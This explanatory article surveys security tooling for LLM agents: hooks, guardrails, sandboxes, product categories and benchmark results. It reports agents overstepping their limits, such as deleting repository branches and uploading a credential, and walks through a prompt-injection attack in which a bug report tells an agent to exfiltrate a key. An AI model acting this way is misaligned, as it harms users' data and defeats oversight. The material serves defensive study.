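# Security plugins for LLM agents: guardrails, sandboxes and their gaps

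## What agent security plugins are and what they defend against

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. These agents edit code, read email and run shell commands, often with access to the files and passwords of the person who started them. Security plugins are third-party components that developers attach to an agent to limit the harm it can do. Some filter the text that the model reads or writes. Others check each action before it runs, vet the add-ons that a user installs, or confine the agent to certain files, networks and credentials. The word "plugin" is used loosely here, since many of these components are separate programs or services that don't load into the agent.

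### One trip round the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise the open bug reports of a software project. Her request goes to the harness, the software around the model that runs the agent's loop and executes the model's actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and so is OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on the user's machine and takes messages from chat apps. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request, and sends it to the model.

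The model can only produce output, so to read a bug tracker it outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments (here, one that fetches the open reports). The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, this cycle repeats until the model responds without any tool calls, and that response goes to the user. Anthropic calls each round trip a "turn", whereas OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

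On every call, the model receives the full history, including all earlier tool results, as GitHub's *The agent loop* notes for the Copilot agent. Once the agent reads a bug report, any text a stranger wrote in it is therefore in the same prompt as the developer's request, and the harness resends it on later calls.

Outside code enters the cycle mostly through hooks. A hook is a point at which the harness calls code that someone else supplied. Mistral's *Hooks* describes a plain version, in which the user's own shell commands run at set moments and can block, audit or rewrite tool calls, prompts and model responses. Many hooks cannot stop anything. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* lists 36 of them, of which 11 accept a decision such as a block or a demand for approval. For security the main points come in this order:

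| Point | What outside code can do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt reaches the model | Read the request and history, and stop the run | `before_agent_run` in OpenClaw |
| After the model requests a tool call, before it runs | Allow it, block it, change its arguments or ask a person | `before_tool_call` in OpenClaw, `PreToolUse` in Claude Code |
| While the tool runs | Limit the files, networks and credentials within reach | A sandbox |
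| After the tool returns | Replace the result or add a note to it | `PostToolUse` in Claude Code |
| Before a message leaves for a chat channel | Rewrite or cancel it | `message_sending` in OpenClaw |
| When someone installs an extension | Inspect it and refuse the installation | `before_install` in OpenClaw |

What a plugin can do depends on small differences between harnesses. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code hook that runs after a tool can replace the tool's output before the model sees it. OpenClaw's `after_tool_call` hook can only observe, so a plugin that needs to rewrite the tool's result has to use another hook. Third-party plugins also can't use several of OpenClaw's conversation hooks, including the one that can block a prompt, until the operator allows it in the settings.

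### Skills, plugins and tool servers

The developer's agent reaches the bug tracker through an add-on, and add-ons come in several kinds. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which a harness connects to outside tools and data. In Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* the arrangement has two sides: a developer exposes data through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. A plugin is code that loads into the harness itself, usually with the harness's own privileges. (Some toolkits use the word more narrowly: in Strands Agents a plugin is a convenient bundle of hooks with their configuration and tools.)

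*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills to applications that a user installs, and plugins to extensions that run with the system's own rights. This is consistent with OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, which advises operators to treat both plugins and skill folders as trusted code. The same advice must also apply to a security plugin that loads this way, because installing it gives its maker the access that a malicious plugin would have.

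### A check on text and a limit on access

A guardrail inspects text or a proposed action and then allows, alters, blocks or escalates it. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials a program can reach. Vendors sell both as protection for agents, but the two fail in different ways.

A guardrail decides what is safe by matching fixed patterns or by asking another model, and either method can be wrong. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* and found problems with both. Attackers who adapt to a model-based detector often get past it, while rules take a lot of human work and transfer poorly to new situations. They attribute much of the error to the lack of a clear line between safe and unsafe instructions.

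Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to approve or block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second comes from a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it.

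A sandbox restricts an agent's access regardless of what the agent reads. If a file containing a password is outside the sandbox, no wording in a bug report can make an agent inside read it. But a sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own guardrails. A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of permitted access. For example, an agent allowed to comment on bug reports can post a secret in a comment. Sandboxes also need upkeep, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation.

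The case for using both is fairly strong. OpenClaw's hooks can veto a tool call, but according to OpenClaw they cannot allow anything that the sandbox or the approval rules forbid.

The older safeguard is to ask the user. Claude Code used to request approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but most were probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by including one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests in each session. Participants refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the participants worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Still,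 refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a drop that is hard to explain by the practice setting alone.

### The threats

Makers of security plugins claim to address roughly six threats, some of which are causes of harm and some the harm itself.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads and that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. Kim and colleagues describe how a public web page or document can carry the instruction until an agent retrieves it, and they cite attackers who used prompt injection to access private GitHub repositories. In EchoLeak, another case they describe, a malicious document in a company email led an AI system to send sensitive data to an attacker's server without any action by the user. Injected instructions can also arrive by chat, and *OpenClaw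 Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) rates crafted messages sent through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord as a critical threat to OpenClaw.

Malicious extensions are skills, plugins or tool servers that someone built or altered to do harm. The harmful part can be ordinary code or a sentence in a tool's name or description, which the harness includes in the model's prompt before the model has called any tools.

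Agents that keep memory between sessions are also vulnerable to tampering with that memory or with their settings. Niu and colleagues point out that OpenClaw and similar agents reload their memory and configuration files at every start and treat them as authoritative, without checking whether the contents have been altered. An instruction that gets into one of these files therefore remains after the conversation that introduced it ends.

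These attacks tend to result in leaked credentials and destructive commands. Working from OpenClaw's source code, Huang listed access tokens and API keys that it stores in unencrypted files, where anyone who can read the disk can read them. This does not show that anyone stole the keys.

The same harms also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a live database's structure. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic lists four causes of these harms: overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but oversteps; honest mistakes, where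 it misjudges what an action will affect; prompt injection; and a model that pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic's answer to all four is to block the action. This matters when choosing a tool, because a filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch an agent that picks the wrong job to delete. A check on the action can catch the deletion whatever led to it, provided that the action looks wrong based on the information available to the check.

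### A bug report with a hidden instruction

The developer in the earlier example wanted a summary of the reports on a public project, where anyone can file one. Below an ordinary account of a crash, one report contains instructions for an AI agent to find an access key on the developer's machine and send it to an outside address. The developer has not read this report because she asked for the summary to avoid reading the reports herself.

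In the first round trip, the model calls the bug tracker's tool, and the harness returns all the reports, including the hidden passage. A filter on incoming text could catch the passage at this point. If the filter misses it and the model treats the passage as part of the job, then in the next round trip the model calls a tool to read the file with the key. A rule could refuse that call, or a sandbox could have kept the file out of reach from the start. The model then makes another call to send the key away. A rule could refuse this call because the destination is unknown, and a limit on egress, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, would stop the connection even if the request looked harmless. If none of these defenses stops the attack, the model writes its summary, which may be good, and the developer sees nothing odd.

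Each step looks normal on its own because coding agents routinely read configuration files and make web requests. The combination is suspicious because nobody asked for it. Anthropic discusses a nearly identical case for auto mode. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the tool results so that the hidden passage cannot mislead it. Sending secrets to an outside address conflicts with the user's request, whatever prompted the agent to do it. The drawback is that if an agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the number came from a real query or the model made it up.

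With small changes, the example covers the other threats too. The instruction could arrive in a skill the developer installed to format her summaries. The agent could save the passage to its memory, so that the next session begins with it. Or the agent could mistakenly copy a live key from a crash log into the summary, without any hostile passage.

### From chatbot filters to OpenClaw

The earliest of these tools were chatbot filters that screened prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its rules) and both prompts and answers for harmful content. A chatbot returns only text, so there was little else to inspect. Kim and colleagues observe that these filters are still useful for agents, but that agents also need checks on where their data comes from, which tools they call and in what order. Starting in 2025, developers could get toolkits built for agents, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall.

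OpenClaw brought agent security to the attention of many more people in 2026. It gave ordinary users an agent with lasting access to their files, credentials and accounts, and an official skills marketplace, ClawHub. By June, Niu and colleagues could cite more than 1,184 malicious skills found on ClawHub and over 130 entries for OpenClaw that year in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many security plugins for OpenClaw followed. Harness makers have also been building similar checks into their products. For example, Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 as an option for Claude Code users, and set August 14 as the date when new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would begin starting in auto mode.

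## How the tools are sorted into categories

Directories of agent security products had hundreds of entries by late 2026, and they group the products differently. Most sort by product type, roughly as vendors sell the products. But an operator who wants to predict how a tool would handle the instruction planted in the bug report needs to know where the tool sits in the system, how it decides and when it acts.

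### By product type

The Agent Security Index, an online directory that does not sell rankings, listed 102 tools in six categories on November 20, 2026. The table compares the number of tools in each category with the number in the Index's report *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026*. That report also gave the share of tools in each category that were open source or had an open-source edition.

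| Category | What the tools do | Nov 20 | Oct 24 | Open source, Oct 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails | Filter what a model reads and writes | 17 | 16 | 31% |
| MCP gateways and scanners | Control which tools an agent can reach, or check servers and skills for flaws | 17 | 14 | 79% |
| Agent runtime security and posture | Find a company's agents, watch them and enforce policy | 23 | 12 | 8% |
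| Red teaming and evals | Attack models and agents on purpose to find weaknesses | 16 | 14 | 64% |
| Agent identity and authorization | Give agents their own credentials and permissions | 16 | 15 | 13% |
| Agent audit and observability | Record what agents did | 13 | 12 | 75% |

This grouping is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it doesn't show what a tool can stop. Red-teaming tools look for weaknesses and audit tools keep records, so most of the 29 products in those two categories would have blocked nothing in the bug-report example. The runtime category nearly doubled in four weeks, but this is weak evidence about the market, because the directory's editors may have been adding older products as well as new ones.

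None of the Index's six categories is for sandboxes. The Index puts NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs each agent in its own sandbox, under runtime security and posture ("posture" means how safely something is set up). ProjectRecon's *awesome ai agents security*, a list on GitHub, has a section for sandboxing. Someone who chooses tools by the Index's categories could end up with a filter, a gateway and an audit log, but nothing to stop the agent from reading a file of passwords.

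Products that do several jobs are hard to categorize. The Index puts each product in one category, since its counts add up to its total. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), which had 457 vendors in 14 categories by October 14, 2026, allows several. In June, when the map had 294 vendors, *About this Map & Methodology* listed 184 under governance, 154 under runtime and guardrails, and 65 under gateways. Those three categories alone total 403, so some vendors were counted more than once. Prompt Security also sells guardrails, so the map includes its own competitors.

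OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, sorts tools by the stage of development or operation at which a team would use them. Its *AI Security Solution Landscape* for agents also identifies which security duties and threats each product covers, which helps a company divide the work between developers and security staff. OWASP publishes separate landscapes for agents, LLM applications and red teaming, and a product can be in more than one. The vendor Straiker is in all three, according to a post on its own website (Modalavalasa, 2026, *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update*).

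*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) divides earlier work into monitoring, gateways and policy checks, guardrails, access control, and evaluation. The paper found that these categories do not show which of an agent's actions a control can check, so it sorts the controls again by position.

### By position, method and timing

A control can inspect only what passes the point where it sits. Toyoda and colleagues distinguish eight designs, from no control at all to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these designs share a position and differ in other ways, such as how much traffic the installation forces through a gateway. For choosing a product, four positions are enough:

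- **In the prompt.** Safety rules reach the model as instructions. The model may misread or ignore them, and no other software enforces them.
- **In the harness process.** Code at a hook can inspect a tool's name and arguments before the tool runs. It may have no say over what a program does once it has started.
- **At a gateway.** The gateway receives the full content of each request sent through it, but nothing from tool servers that run as local processes or from code that opens its own network connection.
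- **In the operating system.** Monitoring in the kernel covers nearly every action, but its records leave out the content of what the agent sent.

AMTSO, which sets standards for testing security software, makes a similar division in its draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026). The draft's definition of an agentic security product includes proxies, libraries inside the agent, browser components and operating-system controls.

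How a tool decides affects the kind of mistakes to expect. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and the operator can find out why. A trained classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a model built for screening that can catch wording no rule anticipated. A judging model, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, compares an action with what the user asked for. Some tools leave the decision to a person. Many products combine methods. For example, Cisco's MCP Scanner can run pattern rules, a language model and a Cisco service, together or separately. An accuracy claim for such a product means little unless the vendor states which methods were running.

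When a control runs determines what it can still prevent. A scan before installation can keep a malicious skill off the machine, but only if the harmful part is already in the skill. A check before an action can stop the agent from sending out a key, and a sandbox limits the action while it runs. An audit log can help the developer work out afterwards which key to replace.

### Five products in all four schemes

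An operator might plausibly compare the five products in the next table. NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for adding checks around a model, agentgateway is an open-source gateway, and SkillSpector is NVIDIA's scanner for skills. SecureClaw, from the security company Adversa AI, adds a plugin and a skill to OpenClaw. The plugin audits the installation's settings, and the skill gives the model safety rules. Strands Box is a sandbox from AWS. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes it as a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon.

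| Product | Product type | Where it sits | How it decides | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Guardrail | Around the model call, often in the application's own process | Rules that the developer writes, some of which ask a model | Before and after the model responds, and around tool calls |
| agentgateway | MCP gateway | Gateway | Fixed rules on MCP traffic, plus checks on text | Before a call reaches the tool server, and when the result returns |
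| SkillSpector | Skill scanner | Outside the running agent | 71 fixed patterns, with an optional review by a language model | Before installation |
| SecureClaw | Add-on for one harness | Harness process (plugin) and prompt (skill) | Fixed checks in the plugin; the agent's own model applies the skill's rules | When an audit runs, and as the model chooses an action |
| Strands Box | Sandbox | Operating system, with checkpoints for commands, code, tool calls and network traffic | Fixed rules | Before and during an action |

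Most of these products don't fit neatly into one category. SecureClaw includes a plugin, which runs as code whatever the model does, and a skill, which works only if the model follows its instructions. Strands Box enforces limits through the operating system and through policy rules, which don't fully overlap. If the operator grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces that grant, but Help Net Security notes that the policy rules never check reads and writes to the file.

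NeMo Guardrails can also work at a gateway. Red Hat's MCP gateway, for example, uses it to check tool calls. A tool's position therefore depends partly on how it is installed, and a buyer can't always tell it from the product's name.

Readers can also use the table to find gaps in a planned combination of tools. For example, neither NeMo Guardrails nor SkillSpector limits which files a running command can open, so combining them leaves that gap even though they differ in type, position and timing.

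### Products that share a label

Tools in the same category can work very differently. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateway vs MCP scanner* (2026) splits 18 MCP security tools into 13 gateways, four scanners and one product that does both. A scanner examines a server or skill before anyone trusts it and reports the risks, but it controls nothing while the agent runs. As the Index points out, someone can still misuse a server that passed its scan. A gateway operates while the agent runs and handles every call routed through it.

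Gateways also differ in what they do. According to the listings in Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners*, Microsoft's gateway routes requests and handles authorization, Lasso's masks sensitive data, and agentgateway has inspected tool outputs by default since version 1.7.0, released in October. In the bug-report example, a gateway that checked only permissions would let the reports through with the hidden passage still in them, because the developer's agent is allowed to read them. A gateway that inspected tool outputs might catch the passage.

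The runtime category is even looser. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* groups OpenShell with HOL Guard, which pauses risky actions on a developer's machine until the developer approves them, and Deckard, a scanner that finds unapproved agents in a company. Deckard is read-only, so it can show a security team that an agent exists but can't block the agent's actions.

### Mappings to threat lists

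Vendors often describe their products by the threats they address, using two public catalogues. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists ten risks, each with a code. For example, ASI01 is the hijacking of an agent's goals through planted content, ASI02 is the misuse of legitimate tools, ASI04 covers compromised plugins and tool servers, and ASI06 is the poisoning of an agent's memory. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

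Both give buyers, vendors and researchers a shared vocabulary. Kim and colleagues relate seven features of an agent's design, such as its memory and its access to sensitive data, to ATLAS and to OWASP's older list for LLM applications. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a mapping of 51 AI vulnerabilities to established security and compliance frameworks, which should help companies that are audited.

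A vendor's mapping lists the risks a product is meant to address. It doesn't include a success rate, and a vendor can claim to cover a risk after addressing only one of the ways it arises. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, published by Zuplo, which sells API gateways, says a gateway can mitigate at least half of the ten risks because every tool call, message and resource access is ultimately an API request. That may be true of an agent whose tools are all remote services, but a coding agent can delete a folder with a shell command without making an API request.

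Independent mappings of tools to risks can also be imprecise. In March, Yuntona's *The Security Index for Generative & Agentic AI* (2026) tagged 147 tools with OWASP risks. It gave LLM Guard, a toolkit that scans a model's inputs and outputs, the tag for compromised plugins and tool servers. A text scanner might detect a malicious tool description, but it would not inspect the tool's code.

A threat list becomes more useful when someone builds tests from it. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) announced a test plan with 32 scenarios matched to ATLAS and the OWASP list for LLM applications. Eight of them check that harmless material gets through. The company complained that vendors' claims had until then rested on their own testing. The complaint is fair, but it also promotes the company's services. The scenarios mostly concern text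 going into and out of a model, so a good score would be weak evidence of how a product handles shell commands.

### Owners, prices and abandoned projects

The Index listed 42 of its 102 tools as open source in November. The October count of 37 included 16 tools that also had a commercial offer, so the 42 probably include some whose free edition is only part of the product. In October, the Index had no public price for 38 of the 62 tools that were not purely open source.

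In November the Agent Security Index marked 28 tools as acquired or parent-owned. That label is broad enough to include agentgateway, apparently because a foundation hosts the project. In the more precise October report, 23 tools had acquisition records, 14 of them first dated in 2026, although two concerned the same deal and six deals had only been announced. Six of the 16 guardrail products had an acquisition record, compared with one of the 14 MCP tools.

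Large security companies did much of the buying. Check Point now sells Lakera Guard under its own name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reported in February that Check Point was also acquiring Cyata, which finds and governs agents, and that Proofpoint had bought Acuvity. In April, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Koi, thought to be worth over $400 million, and announced plans to buy the gateway company Portkey. In August, SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported a purchase by a company outside the security trade. OpenAI's plan to acquire Promptfoo, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in March, has the most obvious conflict of interest, because Promptfoo's customers use its tools to find weaknesses in AI systems, including OpenAI's.

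Free tools can also lose their maintainers. LLM Guard's maintainers archived it on July 9, 2026, with a notice that they no longer develop it. The project belonged to Protect AI, and the Index links it to the same acquisition as Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS. The acquisition may have ended the project, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Vigil, another prompt injection scanner, last received new code in January 2024, and MCP-Shield in April 2025. Both were still in the Index in November 2026.

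Neglect matters because security tools have vulnerabilities too. Docker's MCP gateway had a serious one that let a malicious container image run code on the host machine. Docker fixed it in version 0.42.2, but an abandoned project would have nobody to publish a fix.

The Index's editors check each listing against the vendor's site, GitHub or another public source. This confirms what the vendor offers, but it is not evidence that the tool works. The listings also have a field for laboratory tests, but in November it still showed "Lab: pending" for all 17 guardrail products and all 17 MCP tools.

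## Filters on what the model reads and writes

Products sold as prompt-injection firewalls, content filters or guardrails mostly work by checking a piece of text and determining what should happen to it. The text may be a user's request, the result of a tool call, the model's answer or the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

### From captured text to a decision

In the bug-report example, the bug tracker's tool returns the reports that contain the hidden passage. Code at a hook or gateway has to copy that result and pass it to the filter. The filter can't check anything the code leaves out.

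The filter may then split the text. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* checks for toxic language one sentence at a time. Splitting makes a bad sentence harder to miss in a long report, but it also removes the context around it.

The filter then scores the text using fixed patterns, a trained classifier or a judging model. A pattern might be a forbidden phrase or the format of an access key. A classifier produces a number for how closely the text resembles known attacks. A judging model answers a written question about the text, such as whether it breaks a company's policy, and usually takes longer than the other two.

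The filter compares the score with a threshold. Two detectors with similar overall accuracy across thresholds can catch very different shares of attacks at the threshold an operator chooses. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) compared two versions of PromptGuard, Meta's detector for injected instructions, on English text. The old version scored 0.987 and the new one 0.98 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text across all thresholds. With thresholds set so that each version wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%.

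Finally, based on the result, the software can let the text pass, redact part of it, block it or prompt the model for a new response.

### What each check can see

A filter's view depends on its place in the loop. Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, demonstrated this for the monitoring company Datadog with almost the same attack as in the bug-report example. A user asks an agent to summarise a GitHub issue, and text hidden in the issue tells the agent to fetch a secret and include it in the reply. Datadog's AI Guard evaluated the exchange at six points, with blocking switched off so that the attack could run to the end:

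| Text that AI Guard checked | Verdict | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Safe | 1.83 s |
| The call to read the issue | Safe | 1.88 s |
| The text of the issue | Indirect prompt injection | 1.46 s |
| The call to fetch the secret | Data exfiltration | 2.16 s |
| The secret that the tool returned | Sensitive data, indirect prompt injection | 1.56 s |
| The final answer | Data exfiltration, jailbreak | 1.55 s |

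A filter that checked only the user's input would have found nothing, because the request was harmless. Only the check on the issue's text could have kept the hidden passage from the model. A check on the final answer can catch a secret in the reply, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent the secret elsewhere with a tool call.

Matsuzaki ran the same attack against an agent managed by Amazon's Bedrock service. There, developers can add a check only inside the function that carries out a tool call. That function receives the details of the current call but not the conversation, so the check can't judge whether fetching a secret fits the user's request. Amazon's filter did detect the secret in the tool's output. Datadog sells AI Guard, and a demonstration with one obvious attack doesn't measure accuracy. But the two checks received different information because of the architecture,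 regardless of which filter is better.

Some of what an agent does never reaches a text filter. If the agent runs a script that reads a live key and sends it elsewhere, the filter may get only the command and whatever the script prints. If the agent copies the key into its summary by mistake, there is no injection for an injection detector to find, but an output filter that recognises keys might catch the leak.

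### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for programmable "rails", which are checks that a developer defines and attaches to different stages of an exchange. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes five kinds:

- **Input rails** check the user's message before the model receives it.
- **Retrieval rails** filter documents that the application fetches as background for the model.
- **Dialog rails** steer the course of a conversation.
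- **Execution rails** check tool calls, their arguments and their results.
- **Output rails** check the model's response before the user receives it.

A rail can be as simple as a yes-or-no question to a language model. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* puts the user's message in a prompt below a short company policy and has the model decide whether to block the message. The sample policy's rules are for a chatbot. They forbid harmful data, requests to impersonate someone and attempts to make the bot respond inappropriately. A developer who wants the rail to check for leaked keys or planted instructions has to add that to the policy.

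The same document explains how to add rails to an agent built with LangChain, a popular framework. The rails run before and after every model call, including the calls between tool uses, but they check only the main text of a message. They don't check the arguments of a tool call, which are in another field, and tool results bypass the input rails. In the bug-report example, the input rail would run again after the tool returned the reports, but it would not check them.

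NVIDIA recommends using output rails to check at least the final answer. When a model requests a tool, however, the main text of its message is often empty, and a rail that relies on a judging model may flag the empty text as a violation. Developers can avoid this by turning output rails off, but NVIDIA warns that doing so also removes their protection.

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes an experimental engine that closes part of the gap. The engine checks that the model calls only tools the developer has declared, with arguments of the right form, and that each result belongs to an earlier call. If a check fails or cannot finish, it blocks the request. But it doesn't inspect the content of tool results for safety, so a well-formed result with a hidden instruction passes. If a developer misspells the name of a tool rail, the toolkit can fall back to its older engine, which doesn't run these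 rails, and only log a warning. Developers can set it to raise an error instead.

Developers can fill the remaining gap by checking tool data themselves. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an endpoint where an application can send tool data to be checked before the model receives it. This protection depends on the developer remembering to send every result.

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that the first layer of guardrails added about half a second of delay and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further layers raised detection toward 99% with little extra delay. The tests covered harmful content, off-topic requests and jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence about how well guardrails detect instructions planted in a bug report.

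### Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI is a Python framework made up of small checks called validators. A developer picks validators from a public collection, the Guardrails Hub, or writes new ones, and combines them into a "guard" around the model. Some validators search for a given string, while others compare text with the system prompt to detect a leak or use Microsoft's Presidio software to find personal data.

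The framework gives developers unusually fine control over what happens after a check fails. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows the options with a validator for toxic language and a model that responds "damn you!". The guard can return the text unchanged and log the failure, raise an error, or return nothing. It can also apply a fix, which here deletes the offending word and returns "you!", or tell the model what was wrong and ask for a new answer. A combined option applies the fix, checks the text again, and asks for a new answer only if the text still fails.

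Redaction works well when a placeholder can stand in for the missing part. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on fail actions*, a validator replaces a person's name and email address with labels and keeps the rest of the sentence. As the "you!" example shows, text can pass a check and still be useless. The result could be worse with an agent, because an altered file name or address might change what an action does.

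According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, an application that streams output to the user as the model produces it can log a failure or raise an error, but it can't fix the output or retry. Guardrails AI also recommends raising errors in more complex applications, so that the developer's own code can decide how to handle each kind of failure.

Two security problems affected the framework itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) lists a critical flaw in versions up to 0.6.7. When a developer installed a validator from the Hub, the framework ran a script named in the validator's listing, which gave an attacker a way to run code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an attacker published a malicious version of the framework, 0.10.1, on May 11, 2026, on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Researchers identified it within about two hours. The maintainers found no evidence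 in their own systems that user data had leaked, but those systems would not necessarily show what the package sent elsewhere. The maintainers told anyone who had installed it to replace every credential on the machine.

### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall is Meta's open-source toolkit for agents, and Meta uses it in its own operations. Its three main scanners work only on text, so they would miss an instruction in a screenshot.

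The first, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier for user input and tool results. It looks for explicit jailbreak wording, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Its predecessor was also meant to detect subtler attempts to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted, so Meta narrowed the new version's scope. A hidden passage that reads like a routine step in a bug report is now largely outside that scope. On a data-centre graphics chip, the larger model takes about 92 milliseconds to check a passage of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and a smaller one takes about 19.

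AlignmentCheck, which Meta calls experimental, is meant to cover such cases. It gives a large language model the user's goal, the agent's previous steps, its latest action and any reasoning it has stated. The model then decides whether the action serves the goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues point out that agents often reveal the problem in their reasoning, for example by writing that they are transferring money because of instructions on a website. Stated reasoning helps, but AlignmentCheck can work without it. In one published record, the agent wrote no reasoning, and AlignmentCheck still flagged its visit to a website the user had not mentioned.

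Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool results directly. Its standard prompt has the judging model accept an action when in doubt, which reduces false alarms but lets through harmful actions that seem related to the task. AlignmentCheck's results depend heavily on which model does the judging. On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of them attacks, Llama 4 Maverick detected more than 83% of the attempts to redirect an agent and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Much smaller Llama models raised many more false alarms.

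The third scanner, CodeShield, looks for known insecure patterns in code that an agent writes. A first pass takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases, and a slower analysis handles the rest. In a test on hand-labelled code, 96% of its warnings were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure code. CodeShield is useful against accidental weaknesses in new software, but it isn't meant to decide whether an agent should be reading a particular file.

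Meta tested the scanners PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 agent tasks and matching attacks. The scanners went step by step through existing records of ten language models, each of which had done the tasks once normally and once with malicious instructions in the tool results. If the scanners flagged a correct run, the task no longer counted as completed. If they flagged a successful attack, it counted as stopped.

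| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The two scanners together stopped about 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded. They also kept the agents from completing about 11% of the tasks they would otherwise have finished, nearly all of it because of AlignmentCheck. Per 1,000 runs of each kind, that is 159 fewer successful attacks and about 50 fewer completed tasks. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the loss modest, but where agents are seldom attacked, the lost tasks would be the effect people notice every day.

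The results probably overstate how many attacks the scanners would stop, because a flag at any point in a record counted as stopping the attack, even if it came after the harmful action. They may also overstate the harm from false alarms, since a live agent might recover from one and finish the task some other way. The malicious instructions were all of one type, which Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge is a narrow class. The records also came from models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which are much older than the models in agents today.

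### Hosted services

Check Point's Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor run on the provider's servers. The operator's software sends each piece of text over the network and receives a verdict. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard*, the service accepts a single message or a whole conversation, reports whether it flagged anything, and can list the result of each detector. With a hosted filter, the operator doesn't have to run a model, but the provider receives all the text it checks, which could include the secrets the filter is supposed to protect.

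GuardionAI, which sells a competing filter, published figures for three of the four in its *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Azure Prompt Shields caught 27.9% of attacks, Model Armor 10.7% and Bedrock 5.7%, with typical delays of 169 to 445 milliseconds. GuardionAI's own product came first with 84.6%, but it also wrongly flagged 16.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for Azure, 4.7% for Model Armor and 0.3% for Bedrock, so part of its lead may come from a stricter threshold. The leaderboard has no results for Lakera Guard or for LLM Guard, which its maintainers have since archived.

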